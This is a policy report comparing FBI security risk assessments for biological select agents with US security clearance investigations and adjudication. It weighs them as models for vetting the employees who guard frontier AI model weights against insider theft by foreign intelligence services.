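# FBI Security Risk Assessments and National Security Clearances as Models for Vetting Staff Who Guard AI Model Weights

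## The two vetting systems and the problem of insiders at AI companies

The United States government has two different ways of deciding whether to trust a person with something dangerous. People who handle certain listed pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, must pass a security risk assessment (SRA), in which the FBI searches records to check whether the law bars them from access. People who handle classified information must hold a security clearance, which a federal agency grants after a background investigation and a judgement of the person's character and loyalties. Congress created the SRA after the anthrax letters of 2001. The clearance system took shape in the early 1950s, with forerunners in the Second World War.

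Neither system was built for the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Those companies hold files that foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to want, and some security specialists now think their staff need similar vetting. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, lists vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among the field's priorities. The contributors did not rate it among the ten most important, most of which concerned technical protections and government deterrence.

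### What one employee can take

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called model weights, which training adjusts, at great expense, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, describes them as the crown jewels of an AI company's work.

The description rests on the fact that a model costs far more to build than to run. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. To run a stolen copy, a thief needs only some computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. These prices are historical, but the large gap remains. The thief also escapes any limits and monitoring the company imposes on its customers. Models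 that a company has built but not released are tempting for the same reasons, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that a malicious employee can do much more damage by using such a model.

RAND counted 38 routes by which an attacker might reach the weights. Most of the familiar ones are digital, and a hacking campaign usually has to combine several. The attackers get their own code running on a company machine, steal credentials, work their way up to an account that can read the weights, and then move terabytes of data out unnoticed. An employee with the right access can skip most of these steps. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on tampering with AI models, likewise notes that insiders don't need an elaborate intrusion because they already have working credentials and know the systems. Insiders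 can also help with attacks that look purely technical. For example, RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device once someone plugs it in.

Recruiting an employee is not always the better option for a foreign intelligence service. A state that already has hackers and tools can launch another attack for much less than the tools cost to develop. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. The files are huge, which makes copying easier to spot, and most people who work with a model need to use it but not to read the raw numbers. An employee is therefore worth more than a hacking campaign mainly if they are one of the few who can read the weights directly, or if they can let someone else in.

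A later RAND report extends the same framework to the insights behind the models. According to the report, these insights are held in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. To protect them, a company has to worry about a much larger share of its staff than it does to protect the weights.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts one leak of a leading model, and arguably a second, citing reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The lack of confirmed thefts is only somewhat reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

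### How a foreign service gets an insider

Here, an insider is a person with authorized access who steals, leaks or sabotages, by choice or under pressure. The US government's definition, which *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes, is wider and includes people who do harm unwittingly. Foreign intelligence services can acquire an insider in several ways, and the differences matter a good deal for vetting.

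One way for an intelligence service to get an insider into a company is to send someone to apply for a job, which RAND calls candidate placement. The service can choose an applicant with good qualifications and no criminal record, because employers look for both. Any warning signs will be in the person's history and contacts, such as a gap in their background, an undisclosed relationship, or an unexplained source of money.

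An intelligence service can also recruit an employee who joined in good faith. RAND classifies this under bribes and cooperation, which can include motives other than money. Even a perfect investigation at the time of hiring could find nothing, because the recruitment had not yet happened. An investigator might notice a vulnerability, such as heavy debt, but most people with debts do not become spies.

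Insiders can also be coerced, which RAND's list calls extortion. A government can threaten an employee's parents or children if it can reach them. The employee may be honest, loyal and solvent, with a spotless record, and may comply unwillingly. An investigator could identify this exposure in advance by finding out who the relatives are, where they live and what that government can do to them. It is uncomfortable to hold this against an employee who has done nothing wrong.

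RAND's experts differed widely over how feasible these human routes are, but they came much closer to agreeing that insiders are a significant source of risk and that companies should put serious effort into reducing it.

In the clearest case so far from a leading AI company, a federal jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The US Department of Justice, in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, said that Ding had stolen thousands of pages of confidential information about AI technology for the benefit of China. Bloomberg Government (2026), in *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, reported that the documents concerned AI chip technology and that Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired in 2019, took them to build a startup in China.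 Ding looks more like an employee pursuing his own venture than an agent whom an intelligence service had placed or blackmailed. The theft still counted as economic espionage because it was meant to benefit a foreign government.

A more recent case is harder to interpret. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who worked at OpenAI as an engineer. *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (US Department of Justice, 2026) sets out the allegations. FBI Director Kash Patel described protecting such technology as one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights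 (ABC News, 2026, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*).

Alfozan is charged with intercepting oral communications, not with spying. Prosecutors claim that the Saudi government booked flights out of the country for him and his family (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). Judge Alex Tse nevertheless granted bail in November, remarking that "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*). The trial is due to begin on January 20 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Until then, the case is poor evidence about foreign espionage. It does illustrate how much an employee might learn without going near the weights, since executives often used the room he allegedly bugged to discuss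 unpublished research and dealings with the government, according to the complaint.

### The security risk assessment

In the fall of 2001, somebody sent anthrax through the US mail. The letters killed 5 people, made 17 others ill and caused disruption that officials later estimated at more than $5 billion. Congress responded in two steps. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain categories of people, known as restricted persons, from possessing select agents, which are the pathogens and toxins on a government list. The Bioterrorism Act, signed in June 2002, required laboratories to tell the government which select agents they hold and barred access for anyone without a demonstrated need and a government check.

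That check is the SRA, which the law assigns to the Attorney General, who delegated it to the FBI. *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2005) describes how the FBI set it up. In April 2003 the FBI established a Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group at its records complex in Clarksburg, West Virginia, and this group has run the assessments since.

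The laboratory's responsible official, who answers for compliance with the rules, first names everyone who needs access. Each person fills in a form, which the laboratory sends to Clarksburg with two sets of fingerprints. The FBI group searches government databases for anything on the law's list of disqualifiers. It then reports to either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the health department, or the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the agriculture department. That agency makes the final decision on access.

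The rules cover universities and pharmaceutical companies as well as government laboratories. If a laboratory lets an unapproved person handle a select agent, civil penalties can reach $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for the institution. Criminal violations can bring up to five years in prison. Private employers have therefore needed government approval for certain staff for two decades, even when the work involves no classified information.

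Congress intended the SRA, as the inspector general describes it, to keep people who have engaged in crime or terrorism away from dangerous materials. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, written on behalf of the CDC and APHIS, gives the slightly broader aim of keeping select agents from anyone who might intend to misuse them. The law also covers espionage, since an applicant can be refused if a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects them of being an agent of a foreign power. But the FBI group's staff only check whether an agency already has that suspicion and don't open an inquiry of their own, so a spy whom no agency has noticed would pass on this point.

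### Security clearances

A security clearance is a federal agency's finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information. The three levels are based on the harm that a leak could do. Information is Confidential if its disclosure would damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Some intelligence and some special programmes carry further restrictions.

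The governing standard comes from Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton issued in August 1995. *Security Clearance Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) explains that the order limits eligibility, with narrow exceptions, to US citizens whose history affirmatively shows loyalty, honesty and sound judgment. The order also requires "freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion", which comes close to describing the risks posed by the recruited employee and the employee with threatened relatives. Clearance applicants need a favourable record, whereas someone applying to work with anthrax passes an SRA unless the FBI finds a disqualifier.

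A person can get a clearance only if a federal agency sponsors them for a job that requires access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, then conducts the background investigation in about 95% of cases. Its investigators gather the facts but don't make the decision. In the next stage, called adjudication, an official at the sponsoring agency decides by weighing the file against 13 guidelines.

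A favourable decision does not by itself entitle the holder to read any particular information. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, lists three conditions for access. The agency must find the person eligible, it must grant the clearance, and the person must need the specific information for their work. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies one country's missiles has no right to browse the files on another's submarines. Separating clearance from need to know would also be useful in an AI company, where a trustworthy engineer may have no reason to read the weights.

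Many private employees hold security clearances. About 4.2 million people held clearances in October 2019, including 1.4 million at the Top Secret level. Nearly half of those 1.4 million were contractors, counting a few people whom the government could not categorize. Contractors go through the same procedures as federal employees. They are cleared because they do government work that involves classified information, and an employer cannot obtain clearances merely because it has valuable secrets of its own.

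Adjudicators of national security clearances must consider 13 guidelines, the first three of which concern allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. Other guidelines cover debts, drug use and criminal conduct, but the central worry is that a person with access will give secrets to a foreign power, willingly or not.

### Staff who fall between the two

Neither system fits the engineers who look after a frontier model's weights well. They work for private companies, and the weights are generally unclassified commercial property, so they cannot get a clearance in the ordinary way unless they also do classified work for the government. The SRA already covers private staff who handle dangerous but unclassified materials, but Congress wrote it for biological agents and with criminals and terrorists in mind, whereas a foreign intelligence service that wants a model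 can choose people with clean records.

The choice is somewhat urgent because a 2026 presidential memorandum lists personnel vetting among the kinds of help federal agencies may offer willing AI companies, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The form this help should take depends on which model, or which parts of each, would suit private employees who hold unclassified files that a foreign government would try hard to get.

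## What investigators look at: records, questionnaires and interviews

An imaginary engineer has two job offers. She would need an SRA to work at a laboratory that studies anthrax, and a security clearance to work at a defense contractor. She grew up abroad and has been a US citizen for ten years. Her parents still live in her country of birth, where she owns a flat and helps run a friend's software company. She owes $40,000 on credit cards but makes her payments on time. She left her last job after an argument with her manager about some files she had copied. She has never been in trouble with the police.

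A counterintelligence officer, whose job is to stop foreign spies, would want to know most of this before giving her access to something a foreign government wants, even though none of it makes her a spy.

### The SRA form

Applicants for an SRA fill in Form FD-961, which is five pages long and which the FBI (2023) estimates takes an hour and a half to complete. A janitor who needs access fills in the same form as a senior scientist. Applicants give their names and nicknames, date and place of birth, Social Security number, contact details and driver's licence, and list every state they have lived in since they were 18. They also state their citizenships, including any they have renounced, and, if naturalized, give the number and date of their naturalization certificate. They attach a photograph, and a local law enforcement agency takes their fingerprints.

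She then answers nine questions with yes, no or unsure. They cover:

- pending charges for a serious crime
- convictions for a serious crime
- flight from justice
- illegal drug use
- a court finding of mental incapacity, or commitment to a mental institution
- unlawful presence in the United States
- ties to a country that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism
- a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
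- ties to a terrorist organization

If she answers yes or unsure, she must attach an explanation and any supporting documents, such as court papers. Lying is punishable by up to five years in prison. The laboratory's responsible official reviews her answers before the form goes to the FBI, so her employer learns of any drug use or psychiatric commitment she admits.

The engineer can truthfully answer no to all nine questions. She must give her mother's maiden name on the form, because she was born abroad, but nothing else about her parents. No question covers her debts, her foreign property and business, or the copied files. The FBI doesn't ask where she has worked before, where she has travelled or whom she knows.

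Her signature nevertheless allows the Justice Department to look much further and obtain any relevant information from any relevant source, including financial records, intelligence and her medical history. For five years, anyone with relevant information may also share it with the department. In principle, the FBI could order a credit report or call her former manager. But the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* defines an SRA as an "electronic records check", and the FBI's published list of sources includes neither credit reports nor interviews.

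### What the FBI searches

The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), a presentation by two of the group's analysts, lists the searches. Four of them use biometrics, mainly fingerprints, which can expose someone who has changed their name. The FBI's Next Generation Identification system contains criminal and civil records. The Defense Department's biometric system can show whether the military has come across the applicant before, for example overseas. Homeland Security's system covers immigration and terrorism, and a search of Royal Canadian Mounted Police data can reveal a record in Canada.

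Canada is the only foreign country whose police data are on the list. A serious conviction in any other country also counts against an applicant, but the FBI would have to learn of it from the applicant or from some other file.

The remaining searches use the applicant's name and personal details. Many go through the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), the database that police across the country use to look up wanted people. It can show warrants, terrorism entries and whether the applicant is on the no-fly list. The analysts can also use it to reach state and federal criminal histories, immigration records, Canadian court records and a file of people barred from buying guns.

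Another police database, the National Data Exchange (N-DEx), contains incident reports, including complaints, traffic incidents and wellness checks, so it may reveal trouble that never led to an arrest. Accurint, a commercial service, supplies biographical details and some criminal records. Files from the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Defense Department can reveal mental health problems, though presumably only for people with a connection to the military.

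If analysts find an arrest, they check court websites and an FBI file of case outcomes to learn how the case ended. They also look up statutes on Westlaw, a legal database, because the test is the sentence a crime could have brought, even if the judge imposed a much lighter one.

The classified FBI databases are the most important sources for counterintelligence. The presentation describes them as covering criminal matters, terrorism and "any type of on-going federal investigations", which would seem to include investigations of suspected spies. A private employer can buy access to Accurint and Westlaw and read public court records, but it cannot see the FBI's files, so it cannot find out whether the FBI is secretly investigating a job candidate.

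Searches on the engineer would probably produce her immigration history and little else. If the FBI already had concerns about her friend's company, an analyst might find her name in a classified file. Otherwise, the FBI would probably finish the assessment without learning about the company, the flat, her debts or where her parents live. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found in 2005 that the FBI had cut a backlog of 3,855 cases to 401 in about seven months and was routinely processing applications within 45 days.

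### The clearance questionnaire

The engineer at the defense contractor has much more to fill in. Once a federal agency agrees to sponsor her, she completes Standard Form 86 (SF-86), the questionnaire for national security positions. Applicants answer the same questions whether they need a Secret or a Top Secret clearance, according to William Henderson, a retired federal investigator who writes for ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances.

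According to *Personnel Vetting Basics*, a government fact sheet, the questionnaire covers where applicants have lived and worked, their foreign travel and their close associates. Henderson lists foreign ties that applicants must disclose, including involvement in a foreign business, foreign bank accounts, foreign property, votes in foreign elections and foreign roommates. The engineer therefore has to declare her flat and her work for her friend's company. Omitting them would be lying to the government, although she could truthfully leave them off the SRA form.

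The SF-86 has a gap that matters for catching spies. Henderson points out that people with Top Secret access must report any unusual gain of $10,000 or more, but that the SF-86 has no equivalent question. An applicant who had recently received a large payment from a foreign government would have to disclose the bank account if it was abroad, but might have no obvious place on the form to report money paid into an American account.

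*Understanding The Investigative Process* reproduces the form's instructions, which warn that investigators go beyond the written questions and also look into the applicant's honesty and "vulnerability to exploitation or coercion". This part of the process is the most relevant to the engineer's parents.

In November 2023, the White House budget office approved the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire (PVQ), which replaces the SF-86 and the forms for less sensitive federal jobs. Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024) reported that the PVQ takes a new approach to marijuana, mental health and foreign connections. In an article about the form, ClearanceJobs quotes a question on whether the applicant has been more than 120 days late in paying any debt in the past five years. The engineer owes $40,000 but pays on time, so she could answer no, though her credit report would still show the balance.

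The PVQ has barely come into use. The Defense Department's DCSA began using it in April 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform. DCSA started with people making their required five-year updates and had collected just over 300 forms by the end of June. Under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), contractors' staff can submit either the PVQ or the SF-86 for these updates. The council aims to use the PVQ for all vetting by September 2027, so a new applicant in late 2026 would most likely still fill in the SF-86.

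After the engineer submits her questionnaire and fingerprints, the agency runs quick checks. According to Walsh and colleagues, these include checks of her credit, identity and citizenship, and of federal financial and law enforcement databases. Some agencies then grant an interim clearance, which lets an applicant see certain classified information while the full investigation continues. The engineer could therefore start work before anyone contacts her former manager.

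### A Secret investigation

The investigation for a Secret clearance, known as Tier 3, consists mostly of record checks, which ClearanceJobs' *What's Included in a Secret Clearance Investigation* (2021) lists. Investigators look for earlier government investigations of the applicant, criminal records and involvement in FBI investigations. They check with the police wherever the applicant has lived, worked or studied, and order a credit report. They also verify the applicant's addresses, education, jobs and any military service.

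For the engineer, this is already much more thorough than the SRA. The credit report would show her card debts. Her former employer would be asked whether there had been any problems, why she left and whether it would rehire her, so the dispute over the copied files might come out. But much of this checking has traditionally been done by mail. ClearanceJobs (2015) expected the wait for mailed replies to determine how long most Tier 3 cases took, and a cautious employer may give little more than her dates of employment.

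Investigators interview an applicant for a Secret clearance only if other checks turn up a problem or a discrepancy. The government has not published its thresholds for further inquiry, but Henderson infers from reading many case files that they are higher for Secret cases, so a debt large enough to prompt more questions in a Top Secret case may not do so in a Secret one. He considers this a mistake because the same rules on who can be trusted apply at both levels.

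### What a Top Secret investigation adds

A Top Secret clearance requires a Tier 5 investigation, in which investigators interview the applicant and people who know them. The detailed standards for Tier 5 are not public, but those for its predecessor are, though the two may differ somewhat. In October 2016, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most investigations, replaced the older version with Tier 5, according to its *Implementation of Federal Investigative Standards for Tier 4, Tier 4 Reinvestigation* (2016).

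The U.S. government's older *Investigative Standards for Background Investigations for Access to Classified Information*, last modified in December 2004, required a trained investigator to interview every applicant. For each job of six months or more in the past seven years, investigators also had to interview supervisors, coworkers or both. They had to confirm any period of unemployment longer than 60 days, which made it harder to hide time spent training with a foreign intelligence service.

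Investigators also spoke to four references who together had known the applicant for at least seven years. They had to find at least two of the four themselves, because applicants tend to suggest people who will speak well of them. They talked to neighbours to confirm where the applicant had lived for the past three years, and they interviewed anyone the applicant had divorced in the past ten years. A former spouse may know about hidden money or a foreign friend, but may also bear a grudge.

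The record checks went further too. Investigators searched ten years of police records, compared with five for a Secret clearance, and looked for bankruptcies, divorces and other court cases. They ran federal checks on the applicant's spouse or live-in partner and verified the citizenship or legal status of close relatives born abroad. If something looked wrong, they could interview relatives, doctors or anyone else who could help.

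The engineer would find it much harder to hide the copied files from such an investigation. Her manager might say more in conversation than the company would put in writing, and former colleagues might remember the argument. The investigator could ask her how often she sends money to her parents, who else owns the software company, and whether anyone from the government there has ever contacted her.

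Interviewing is expensive. In 2023, DCSA charged other agencies $420 for a Tier 3 investigation and $5,410 for a standard Tier 5, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Investigators have not always done everything the standards require. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 50 investigation reports for a 2006 review. GAO's *DOD Personnel Clearances* found that 47 lacked required documents and 27 left at least one issue unresolved, such as unexplained affluence or potential foreign influence. GAO later estimated that 12% of 3,500 Top Secret reports from July 2008 lacked the required interview with the applicant. A different agency now runs most investigations, so these figures are a poor guide to current practice, but they are a good reason not to assume that every Top Secret holder has gone through every required check.

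### The standards in force in late 2026

The government is replacing its five investigation tiers, including Tiers 3 and 5, with three: low, moderate and high. Secret clearances fall into the moderate tier and Top Secret clearances into the high tier. Each new tier also covers unclassified government jobs with a similar potential for harm, which should make it easier for people to move between agencies without a new investigation.

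The government adopted the new standards in May 2022, but the *Trusted Workforce Policy Index*, an official list of the reform's documents, marks their text as "to be posted soon". This makes it hard to tell from public sources how a high-tier investigation differs from a Tier 5.

Both sets are in use as of late 2026. In April, the FBI became the first agency approved to conduct investigations under the new standards. A second agency followed by the end of June, and the Performance Accountability Council expects all the others to switch by the end of September 2027. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, DCSA still offers the five older tiers, and offers the new ones to early adopters. Because DCSA handles the great majority of cases, the engineer would most likely go through a Tier 3 or Tier 5 investigation.

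Investigations have become faster. From April to June 2026, they took an average of 57 days for moderate-risk positions, which include those needing a Secret clearance, and 82 days for high-risk ones, down from 108 days in the previous quarter. Adjudication and the other steps take additional time.

### Polygraphs

Many clearance holders never take a polygraph. The older standards permitted one in a Top Secret investigation only if the sponsoring agency had an approved polygraph programme. *Personnel Vetting Basics* describes polygraphs as "enhanced" vetting, mainly for jobs in intelligence and law enforcement, and notes that such jobs take much longer to fill. Some agencies also require a medical or psychological examination.

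The engineer would take a polygraph if, for example, her employer had a contract with an intelligence agency that required one. Many other agencies would grant her access to Top Secret information without a polygraph, and the SRA doesn't include one. The polygraph's accuracy is disputed, but it gives an examiner another chance to question the applicant directly.

### Questions for a counterintelligence officer

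The table shows what an officer could expect to learn from each completed file. The Top Secret column is based on the assumption that Tier 5 keeps the main features of its predecessor.

| Question | SRA | Secret (Tier 3) | Top Secret (Tier 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the applicant have serious debts? | No. The FBI's list of sources includes no credit report. | Yes, from the credit report and questionnaire. | Yes, with court records and interviews as well. |
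| Could a foreign government threaten the applicant's relatives? | No. The form asks nothing about relatives beyond a mother's maiden name. | Partly, if the applicant discloses the relatives. | Partly. Investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. |
| Does the applicant have foreign income or property? | No, unless it appears in a federal file. | Partly, mostly from the applicant's own answers. | Partly. Colleagues or a former spouse may know more. |
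| Has the applicant made unexplained trips abroad? | Mostly no. Immigration records may give some clues. | Partly. The applicant must list foreign travel. | Better. An investigator can ask about the purpose of each trip. |
| How has the applicant behaved at work? | No. The FBI doesn't ask about past jobs. | Partly, if former employers reply candidly. | Usually. Investigators interview supervisors or coworkers. |
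| Is the FBI already investigating the applicant? | Usually. Analysts search classified FBI files. | Usually. Investigators check FBI files. | Usually, with federal checks on a spouse or partner too. |

The SRA does well only on the last question, but that is the one a private employer is least able to answer on its own. A company can ask about debts and foreign businesses, order a credit report with the applicant's consent and call former managers, but it cannot lawfully search the FBI's classified files.

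Even a Top Secret investigation depends heavily on the applicant's honesty about foreign ties. American credit reports and police records contain little about overseas flats or bank accounts, and an investigator may have no safe way to question people who live under a hostile government. An investigator can learn, for example, that the engineer's parents exist, where they live and how often she calls them, but will probably not find out that an intelligence officer has visited them unless she mentions it.

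## How the decision is made: a fixed list or a judgement of the whole person

The SRA's fixed list and the clearance system's judgement of the whole person can lead to opposite conclusions about the same applicant, and neither method is always stricter.

### The SRA's fixed list

The nine questions on the SRA form correspond to nine categories of restricted person in the U.S. Code. The legal definitions are more precise than the questions, and a person can remain in some of the categories for life.

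| Category | Who falls into it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Indictment | Anyone under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison | When the case ends without a conviction |
| Conviction | Anyone with a conviction, in any court, for such a crime | No time limit |
| Flight from justice | Fugitives | When the person is no longer a fugitive |
| Drugs | Any "unlawful user" of a controlled substance | When the person no longer counts as a user |
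| Immigration | Anyone in the United States unlawfully | When the person gains lawful status |
| Mental health | Anyone with an official finding of mental incapacity or a commitment to a mental institution | No time limit |
| States that sponsor terrorism | Their nationals, except US permanent residents, and anyone who acts for their governments | When the person gains permanent residence, or stops acting for the government |
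| Military discharge | Anyone with a dishonourable discharge | No time limit |
| Terrorist organizations | Members and anyone who acts for them | When the person leaves |

The federal regulation on access, the eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, states that a restricted person's approval "will be denied or revoked", so officials cannot make an exception for someone they trust. A restricted person who knowingly possesses a select agent can go to prison for up to ten years.

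Holding a security clearance does not exempt a person from the FBI's security risk assessment. In 2003 the Defense Department asked the FBI to exempt about 400 Defense staff because they already held clearances. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reported that the FBI and its partner agencies refused because, they said, the law allowed no such exemption.

The Bioterrorism Act, which FindLaw reproduces, adds three grounds that rest on suspicion. The government may refuse a person whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of:

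- committing a federal terrorism offence
- knowing involvement with an organization that engages in terrorism or intentional crimes of violence
- being an agent of a foreign power

The SRA can stop a spy only if an agency already suspects them, though no charge or conviction is necessary. By law, the FBI searches electronic databases solely to find out whether the person falls into one of the listed categories. An analyst who found an odd pattern of foreign payments would have no category to put it in.

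"Agent of a foreign power" is a term from surveillance law. USLegal's *Agent of a Foreign Power Law and Legal Definition* shows that a foreigner can meet the definition simply by working in the United States as an officer or employee of a foreign power. The test for US citizens is stricter and generally requires knowing involvement in secret intelligence work, sabotage or terrorism. A citizen who does some paid work for a foreign university is far from meeting that test.

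When one of these three grounds applies, the agency in charge can deny, limit or allow access. One plausible reason is that a sudden refusal could alert a spy whom the FBI is quietly watching. The regulation also lets the agency refuse anyone if necessary to protect public health and safety, so the SRA is not purely mechanical, though that clause would fit a reckless scientist better than a spy.

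### The whole-person judgement

Clearance decisions follow Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which took effect in June of that year. The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, who sets the vetting rules for the whole executive branch. The directive contains 13 guidelines. Each describes a concern, then lists conditions that count against an applicant and conditions that can mitigate the concern. The table gives an example of each.

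| Guideline | Counts against the applicant | Can mitigate the concern |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Sympathy with people who commit espionage or sabotage | The applicant did not know of a group's unlawful aims and left on learning of them |
| B. Foreign influence | A relative abroad through whom someone could apply pressure | Contact is casual and rare |
| C. Foreign preference | Failure to disclose a foreign passport | The second citizenship comes only from birth or parents |
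| D. Sexual behavior | Behaviour that exposes the applicant to blackmail | The behaviour no longer gives anyone a hold over the applicant |
| E. Personal conduct | A deliberate omission from a security form | The applicant corrected it before anyone raised it |
| F. Financial considerations | Unexplained wealth | The money came from a legal source |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drunkenness at work | A clear record of abstinence or moderation |
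| H. Drug involvement | Any illegal drug use | Abstinence, with a signed promise to continue |
| I. Psychological conditions | Failure to follow treatment for a condition that may impair judgement | Treatment controls the condition and the applicant keeps to it |
| J. Criminal conduct | A credible allegation of a crime, even without a charge | Time without further offences and a good work record |
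| K. Handling protected information | Storing protected information in an unauthorized place | Poor training or unclear instructions |
| L. Outside activities | Work for a foreign organization, even unpaid | The applicant stopped on learning of the conflict |
| M. Use of information technology | Unauthorized entry into a computer system | The misuse was minor and meant only to get work done |

Under the whole-person concept, the adjudicator considers all reliable information about the applicant, favourable and unfavourable, past and present, without awarding points for each item. Nine factors help determine how much bad conduct should matter: how serious it was, the circumstances, how often and how recently it happened, the person's age and maturity, whether they acted voluntarily, whether they have changed since, what motivated them, whether it leaves them open to pressure, and how likely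 it is to happen again.

One serious problem can be enough to refuse a clearance, and so can several small ones that form a pattern. The adjudicator can grant eligibility only if it is "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States". Any doubt must be resolved in favor of national security, so an adjudicator who can't tell whether an applicant is safe should refuse. An FBI analyst who finds that none of the SRA's listed disqualifiers apply must report that, even if the analyst has doubts about the applicant.

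SEAD 4 also gives adjudicators options between granting and denying a clearance. They can approve someone with a warning about future incidents, or with conditions such as extra monitoring, restricted access, regular financial statements or counselling. An agency can also waive a substantial problem if the benefit of clearing the person clearly outweighs the concern. The SRA has no similar options for restricted persons.

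### Foreign influence

Guideline B is the part of SEAD 4 most relevant to the engineer from the previous section, whose parents live abroad, and probably the part an AI company would find most useful. It covers divided allegiance and the risk that somebody could manipulate, tempt or threaten the applicant into helping a foreign interest, and even a completely loyal person can fail on the second.

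Contact with a relative, friend or anyone else who is a citizen or resident of another country counts against the applicant only if it creates a heightened risk of exploitation, pressure or coercion. Sharing a home with someone who creates such a risk also counts, even if that person is American. So can substantial property or business interests abroad, and ties that might tempt the applicant to help a foreign person or country by passing on information or technology. Applicants can also fail for concealing a foreign association, having unauthorized dealings with someone from a foreign intelligence service, or behaving abroad in a way that invites blackmail.

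The last two conditions don't depend on anything the applicant has done. One is counterintelligence information indicating that the person's access may involve an unacceptable risk. The other is any indication that foreign officials or nationals are working to make the person more vulnerable. For example, if an intelligence officer has started visiting the engineer's parents, that could count against her even if she knows nothing about it. Under the SRA, an agency would have to suspect the engineer herself.

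The mitigating conditions mostly concern how likely she is to face a real conflict, and how she would resolve it. The adjudicator considers which country is involved, whether it is known for targeting Americans to get sensitive information, and what her foreign contacts do there. Deep and longstanding ties to the United States help, as do contact that is too casual to matter and property too minor to give anyone leverage over her. She also gets credit for promptly reporting any approaches or threats, and for contacts that were part of US government business.

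Her regular calls to her parents don't count as casual contact, so the result would depend heavily on where they live and what they do. If they are retired teachers in a friendly democracy, the agency would probably clear her. If her father manages a state-owned company in a country that spies aggressively on the United States, it might well refuse. Her flat is unlikely to be decisive if it is worth little compared with what she owns in America. Her role in her friend's software company is more of a problem because it also falls under Guideline L, on outside activities, but she could offer to give it up.

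None of this makes her disloyal, and she might reasonably feel that the government was punishing her for where her parents live. SEAD 4 forbids discrimination by national origin but has adjudicators weigh the country where an applicant's relatives live, and it is hard for them to do that without sometimes appearing to discriminate.

### Money and honesty

Guideline F, on finances, covers both debt and unexplained wealth. Someone who is overextended may do something illegal to raise cash. Debt can also be a symptom of other problems, such as gambling or alcohol abuse. Unexplained wealth is a concern because it may come from crime, "including espionage". Adjudicators can overlook debts that resulted from events largely beyond the person's control, such as a divorce or medical emergency, if the person then acted responsibly. The engineer's $40,000 of credit card debt might raise questions about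 whether she lives beyond her means, but her record of paying on time should help her a good deal.

Guideline E, on personal conduct, is mostly about honesty. An applicant who refuses to cooperate or to answer investigators' questions truthfully will normally fail for that reason alone. The rule is severe because a lie about even a small debt gives the adjudicator reason to distrust every other answer.

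The files that the engineer copied at her last job could cause her more trouble than her debts. Guideline K, on handling protected information, covers a company's proprietary information as well as government secrets, and Guideline M covers downloading it to an unauthorized system. Guideline E also mentions releasing proprietary information. If she copied the files by accident and reported it, she has a good defence. If she took them to use in her next job, an adjudicator would have good reason to worry about what else she might take. The SRA has no category for copying files unless it led to a criminal charge. That is a serious weakness in a check for people who would guard model weights.

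### How often each system refuses people

By July 2024, the FBI had completed 88,536 SRAs and found 500 people restricted, about one for every 177 assessments. Because approval lasts at most three years, the total presumably includes many repeat assessments of the same people, so the share of people who ever failed is probably higher.

The restriction rate has hardly changed in 20 years. By the end of 2004, the FBI had found 72 restricted persons in 12,982 completed cases, according to the inspector general. In those early years, the SRA was mainly a check for criminal records. Felony convictions accounted for 53 of the 74 restrictions (two people had more than one), followed by unlawful immigration status with 7. Only one person was restricted as an agent of a foreign power, and none for links to terrorism.

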